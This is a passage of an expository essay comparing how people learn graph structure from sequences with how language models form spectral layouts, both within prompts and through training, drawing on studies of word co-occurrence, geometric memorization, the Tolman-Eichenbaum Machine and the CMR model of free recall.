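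The graphs in most of the language-model studies are a poor choice for this purpose. On a square grid, a hexagonal lattice or a ring of more than three nodes, two linked nodes never share a neighbour. Two-step paths so lead only to invalid words, and two-step smoothing lowers the probability of every neighbour by the same proportion. The ring is worse because its symmetry gives a word's two neighbours the same probability under any amount of smoothing.

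### A limit from existing data

Square grids do allow a rough comparison with people, using the total score. The nodes of a grid can be coloured like a chessboard, so that each step moves to the opposite colour. After an even number of steps, the walk therefore can't be at a neighbour of its starting node. In the memory-error model, paths of even length have a total weight of h/(1 + h), all of which goes to words that can't come next. With a typical person's h of 0.74, that is 43%, so the model's highest possible score on a grid is 0.57.

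Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.90 on the 4 × 4 grid in Arditi's replication. If its predictions came from a table with this kind of blur, h/(1 + h) could be at most 0.10, so h could be at most 0.11. By the end of a long prompt, the model's predictions are therefore much less blurred than the expectations that Lynn and colleagues inferred from most of their volunteers. This difference in errors comes with two qualifications. Researchers infer human expectations from reaction times through a fitted model, but they read the language model's probabilities directly. The limit on h also applies only to the model's predictions. Its vectors could still be blurred, because the last step of its computation exaggerates differences between scores and so could sharpen the predictions.

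With an h of 0.11, a gateway's neighbour across the border would still get about 5% less probability than each of its interior neighbours, a difference of 0.08 bits. That is much smaller than the effect in people, but measurable with enough prompts.

### Has anyone tried it on a model?

No published study appears to examine how a prompted language model divides its probability at a community border. The research is recent and scattered, so one may exist, but the best-known follow-ups to Park and colleagues' work use grids, rings and lines.

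Some studies come close to giving models the task that people face. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues tested models on planning problems with graphs described in words, which tests reasoning about stated links. *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks* (2026) uses graphs with communities. Its prompts list each node's degree and how many times each walk visited it, and ask the model to estimate the number of communities. In one example, a walk of length 301 covers 123 different nodes. The lists leave out the order of the visits, so there is no sequence on which to measure the model's surprise.

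*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan et al., 2025) examined Llama's internal activity instead and reported signals that resemble the errors in temporal-difference learning. Temporal-difference learning can build a successor representation one step at a time. After a step from A to B, it adds one for the visit to A to the discounted visits expected from B, and compares the total with its earlier estimate for A. It then corrects that estimate by a fraction of the difference.

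Such an error should be larger at a border even when learning is complete. Three of a gateway's four neighbours are in its own community, so the visits expected from it are mostly to that community, and a crossing contradicts most of those expectations. With a discount of 0.74, the error at a crossing is about 1.7 times as large as at a step from the gateway to an interior node. A model could therefore have an internal signal that rises at borders while still giving all four neighbours a probability of 0.25. Finding temporal-difference errors in a model would not show whether its predictions have the human bias, so a study would need to measure both.

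To run the test, an experimenter would assign 15 unrelated words to the nodes, prompt the model with a walk of about 1,500 words, and record the probability the model assigns to each neighbour whenever the walk is at a gateway. One walk would not be enough. It would visit each gateway about 100 times and take each of its exits about 25 times, give or take four, so even a perfect counter's estimates would vary by about 0.04, which is as large as the difference that two-step smoothing predicts. Comparing the model with the actual counts from the same walk would remove most of this noise, and repeating the test with many random assignments of words would deal with the rest.

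Tests of models, like the human experiments, need to control for recency. A model that favours recent words would give less probability to crossings between communities even if it had not learned the communities, so the comparison should be between neighbours that last appeared equally far back.

If a border effect remained, the model would not be copying exact word pairs alone, but it might still be copying. If neighbour mixing has made the representations of linked words similar, an induction head may attend to earlier occurrences of both the current word and its neighbours, and copy what followed each. When the neighbours together get half as much attention as the word itself, the prediction is (P + 0.5P²)/1.5, which gives the same table as above. The border test can therefore distinguish exact copying from smoothing, but it would take a separate intervention to tell whether the smoothing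 comes from this inexact matching or from a map of the graph.

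## Is human graph learning closer to reading a prompt or to training?

When Llama-3.1-8B arranges words in a grid, its weights stay fixed, so the next prompt starts without that layout. The circle of weekdays that competed with the shuffled ring came from training, when an algorithm adjusted the weights over a huge amount of text, so every later prompt can draw on it.

The human findings could therefore be a precedent either for the layout in a prompt, if they reflect a fast reorganization that draws on a record of recent items, or for the trained circle, if they reflect a lasting change in how the brain represents the items themselves. Neighbour mixing and double convergence explain only layouts that form within a prompt, so trained features need a separate explanation.

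### A circle of months from word counts

Training can produce spectral features from nothing more than counts of which words appear near each other. Word2vec and similar methods, which are older than large language models, use such counts to give each word one fixed vector. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result that these methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

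M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ measures how often words i and j appear close together (within 16 words in their experiments). If the two words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ and the entry would be zero. A positive entry means the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size.

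Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Waves around the year are then eigenvectors of the 12 × 12 table, as they are on the six-node ring. The months d steps before and d steps after any month have equal weight in the table, and on a wave with k cycles their values add up to 2cos(2πkd/12) times that month's value. This holds for every d, so the table multiplies the whole wave by a single number. If the entries also decrease smoothly as the time between months grows, PCA places the months on a circle.

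On Wikipedia, the entries fall roughly exponentially as the months get further apart. An exponential fall-off around a ring gives exactly the successor representation used in theories of the brain, up to a constant factor, so a method that only counts nearby words can produce the same table as a learner that estimates future visits. If each extra month halves the entry (summed over every route around the year), the matching discount is g = 0.8. The one-cycle circle then accounts for 43% of the variation between months, and the two-cycle patterns account for 22%.

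Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and on the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a circle in both. For the Wikipedia vectors, the researchers had to leave out "May" when computing the components because it is also a verb. Years form a line with two ends, so their waves don't complete a whole number of cycles, and the theory predicts an open loop. The Wikipedia year vectors follow such a loop, with kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

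For places, the researchers built a table for the 48 contiguous US states, with entries that fell exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Its leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This is weaker evidence than the circle of months, because the researchers chose the table's two constants and compared the maps by eye.

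In the most informative test, the researchers removed the direct evidence by setting all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, as if months appeared near each other only by chance. In word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words preserved the circle, because "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words did not restore it.

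Karkada and colleagues explain this robustness with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many words occur. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the number of deleted entries stays at 144, so deleting them matters less as the vocabulary grows. The walk experiments have no equivalent of these other seasonal words. Every item in a walk belongs to the graph, so removing all the links between items would leave nothing to learn from.

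The proofs cover methods that give each word the same vector in every context. The researchers apply the results to large language models because the measured layouts look similar, but they have not derived how those models learn.

### From broad branches to fine ones

The same approach works for trees. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that the average entry of M* for two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them in WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others.

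One of their examples has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged. If a pattern has opposite values on the two branches, multiplying it by the table therefore gives another pattern with opposite values on them, so some eigenvectors must separate plants from animals.

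In the researchers' fit for this example, each extra link multiplies the entry by 0.29. If a word's entry with itself is set to 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1.76, and its pattern gives all seven words the same sign. The next pattern separates plants from animals and has an eigenvalue of 1.38, followed by the patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish, with 0.92 each. Broad distinctions thus come before fine ones, as Nava and Wyart prove for any complete binary tree in which the entries are positive and fall with distance.

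They tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words by measuring how much the space spanned by each tree's leading eigenvectors overlapped with the predicted space. The overlap was much higher than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. They left out ambiguous words, so the result applies to a selection of words that favours the prediction.

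Kiho Park and colleagues, who are not the team behind the grid experiment, had found that the step from a concept to a more specific one is nearly at right angles to the broader concept's vector. They explained this by its usefulness, since it would let a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained almost the same angles from a table of co-occurrences. A layout that looks designed for a task can therefore arise without any such task, in training as well as in a prompt.

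### Learning a graph's links by heart

The work on word counts explains features that models learn from ordinary text. The closest trained counterpart to the walk experiments is in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models from scratch on the links of a single graph. The task was to output a neighbour of a given node, and training continued until the model's weights contained the whole graph.

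A model could store the links as a lookup table, with an arbitrary vector for each node and a separate matrix recording which nodes are linked. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the graph, and nodes that are close together in the graph have vectors with a large inner product. The researchers found geometric memories in transformers (the architecture of the language models discussed so far), in another architecture called Mamba, and in a simple three-layer network. The vectors reflected distances between nodes that had never appeared together in training.

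To show what such a memory can do, they used a graph with many separate paths of equal length leading from one root. They trained transformers on all the links and 75% of the paths, then gave the models the last node of an unseen path and asked for the first node after the root. A model using a lookup table would have to chain up to ten lookups without any guidance on the steps in between. The models succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy. The two ends of a path had similar vectors, so a model could find the root's neighbour that best matched the last node.

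Models given the graph in the prompt fail at this task even when the graph is tiny, at least if they learn the task by ordinary next-word training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against conflating findings about graphs in a prompt with findings about graphs in the weights. The failures Lepori and colleagues found with spatial rules also involved using a graph from a prompt, so they don't show that models can't use a graph they have trained on.

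Geometric memories are surprising because a lookup table is easier to learn. In wide models trained on tiny graphs, the lookup table forms within two training steps, while the geometry takes about 100. The geometry isn't always more compact either, and the same models could store the links with fixed, arbitrary vectors. The researchers call this the memorization puzzle and do not resolve it.

There is a partial answer for a two-layer model that can't store an ordinary lookup table. Training gradually removes all but a few of the smoothest non-constant patterns, even when the vectors have room for all of them. For a ring or a grid, only two patterns remain, so the learned vectors are more strongly spectral than a successor representation. Transformers had less tidy layouts, perhaps because they mix geometry with lookup.

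Some transformers also learned a zigzag, in which neighbours had very different vectors. The six-node ring shows why this can help. If the model scores possible next nodes by the inner product of their positions on the circle, the best match for any node is the node itself, which can't come next. Subtracting half of the alternating pattern's inner product fixes this:

| Compared with | Circle only | Circle minus half the alternating pattern |
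| --- | --- | --- |
| The node itself | 1 | 0.5 |
| A neighbour | 0.5 | 1 |
| A node two steps away | −0.5 | −1 |
| The opposite node | −1 | −0.5 |

Adding links from each node to itself usually removed the zigzag. In neighbour mixing, keeping a word's own vector plays the same role.

These results all come from small models and artificial symbols, but they show that training on single links can produce a spectral layout without a walk through the graph or an instruction to learn distances.

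### The case for each match

The main argument for comparing human graph learning to training is that it lasts. Garvert and colleagues found their graph signal a day after the walk, while people viewed the pictures in random order. A language model with fixed weights would retain nothing from the walk unless someone put it back into the prompt. Neuroscientists generally attribute lasting memories to changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, and synapses are usually compared to a model's weights. However, none of the graph-learning studies measured synapses.

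Some of the human effects also develop slowly. The prefrontal map that Baram and colleagues found emerged between two scanning sessions one to seven days apart. The layout a language model forms from a prompt can't improve unless someone adds to the prompt.

People learn graphs quickly, but this is only weak evidence that their learning is closer to reading a prompt than to training. Garvert and colleagues' volunteers needed only about as much data as one long prompt contains, far less than the billions of words in a training corpus, and other volunteers slowed down at community borders within a single session. However, a training corpus covers a whole language, while the volunteers learned one small graph. On tiny graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed only about 100 training steps, and an experimenter can make each step larger or smaller.

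A long-lasting memory is also weaker evidence for training than it seems. A person might store the individual steps of the walk overnight and look them up when a picture appears, much as a model could use a prompt that was saved and reloaded the next day. The person's synapses would have changed to store a record of the steps, without forming a new representation of each picture.

### A memory in synapses that works like attention

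The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which James Whittington and his colleagues published in 2020, is a concrete example of this possibility. This model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex learns to predict its next observation as it moves around an environment. One part tracks location by updating a vector g with each movement. The other part binds each location to the observation made there and stores the combination as a memory p.

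The model stores memories by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. If we write each p as a row vector, the connections form the matrix M = Σ pᵀp, with one term for each past moment. Given a cue q, the memory returns

qM = Σ (q · p) p.

The left side describes a signal passing through synapses, while the right side describes a search through a list of past events that weights each event by its similarity to the cue. An attention head searches the earlier positions in a prompt in the same way, except that it usually uses the softmax function to turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1.

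Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, derived this relation for a single step of retrieval, leaving out the memory network's nonlinearity. In this case, the location vectors serve as the transformer's position encodings, which mark where each word is in the text.

They also built a modified transformer and trained it in many environments with the same spatial layout. Its attention compared only locations and returned only what the model had seen there. The model also learned how to update its location after each movement. Some of its location units developed regular firing patterns like those of grid cells, and the units that handled memory retrieval resembled place cells. The researchers compared these simulations with known rodent cells and didn't test human graph learning.

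The researchers stress that they base the link between brains and transformers on the mathematical relation, not on similar-looking units. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise treats attention as a functional counterpart of hippocampal retrieval, not an anatomical one. The comparison with Llama is even looser, because an ordinary transformer lacks these modifications. The modified model was also given the direction of each step (north, east, south or west), whereas Garvert and colleagues' volunteers and the models reading a walk were not.

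In this model, learning happens at two speeds. Slow training across many environments produces the grid-like code for space, and fast memories then attach the objects in a new environment to that code. A person who learned this way would resemble both a trained network and a network reading a prompt. The grid-like code, which is the part most like a spectral feature, would come from training.

Mark and colleagues found that people do better on a graph after learning others of the same kind. That result fits this division, although changed study habits might also explain it. Llama seems to work differently in a prompt. Ransome found that its layout moved to another plane when the same words changed places, whereas the modified transformer would keep its code for locations and attach the words to new locations.

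### Recalling a list of words

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares attention with memory for particular events. In free recall, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a nearby word from the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a slowly changing context. Each new word updates the context, and the person links every word to the context in which it appeared. Recalling a word brings back its context, which cues other words.

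The researchers showed that CMR can be written as a type of induction circuit. It differs from the circuit in Arditi's explanation of the grid, where a previous-token head tags each word with the word before it. Here, an earlier head finds the last occurrence of the current word and retrieves its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. Nothing in this circuit copies the preceding word's content, so it wouldn't produce a grid by neighbour mixing.

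However, CMR's context could produce a spectral layout. In a simple version, the context is a weighted sum of the words so far, and each weight shrinks by a factor ρ at every step. If ρ is constant and every node has the same degree, the average context at each node after a long walk is proportional to that node's row of (I − ρP)⁻¹, which is again the successor representation. A person could therefore have a spectral layout in a temporary context without training having changed the items.

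In one setting that gives human-like recall, each new word of a list enters the context with a weight of 0.7. The older context must then shrink by a factor of 0.71 to keep the total length constant. The average volunteer in Lynn and colleagues' study had a similar factor, 0.74, in a model of reaction times. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks and people differed, but a study could estimate both factors in the same people.

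Ji-An and colleagues also measured attention in 12 language models that read a random sequence of words twice. For each attention head, they recorded how attention varied with distance from the current word's earlier occurrence, and fitted CMR to the result. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for bell-shaped curves with the same number of parameters. Many of the fitted rates of context change fell in the human range.

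This comparison favours CMR somewhat. At one extreme setting, CMR always recalls the next word in the list, as an ideal induction head does. A bell curve fits such a sharp peak poorly, and a sharper, lopsided curve would have been a stronger alternative.

The researchers then removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. This made most of the models they tested worse at using earlier text to predict later text than removing random heads did, though they caution that other properties of these heads might be responsible. They didn't give the models a walk through a graph, so the study supports a similarity in how people and models retrieve recent items, but not in how they form a map. They also suggest that synapses in the hippocampus may hold CMR's associations, so in CMR too, the record of events could be stored in synapses.

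### Which human results bear on trained features?

Results from a single session, such as slower responses at community borders, are mainly evidence that sequence statistics carry graph structure. If a text were a long random walk on a graph with equal degrees, counts of nearby words would also be a weighted sum of powers of the transition matrix P. A training method, a fading context and a table of expected visits would then have similar leading patterns, so slower responses at a border don't show which of them a person uses.

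Garvert and colleagues' result is more relevant to trained features because the signal lasted overnight. However, the signal was in the entorhinal cortex, which works closely with the hippocampus, so it might come from retrieved events. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand language, so the human counterpart of a trained word vector is probably stored outside the hippocampus. The slower prefrontal map is a better candidate for a trained feature, although it comes from one small study.

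The closest human parallel to a model's circle of months would be a circle in the brain for the months, which people also learn over years. Nava and Wyart note that researchers have recently found that the brain has some of the geometric structures known from language models. Karkada and colleagues suggest that predicting an animal's next position could produce grid-like patterns in the same way that patterns arise in their word vectors, but they didn't test this against brain recordings.

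Whether people learn a graph's separate links before its overall layout could help separate the two accounts. In the training experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, models stored the separate links first and formed the layout later. With the prompts used by Park and colleagues, the layout had largely formed before predictions improved sharply. Scanning people several times as they learn a graph, and testing their knowledge of single links each time, would show which order they follow. The brain measure would have to be about as sensitive as the behavioural one, or the layout might seem to come later only because it is harder to detect.
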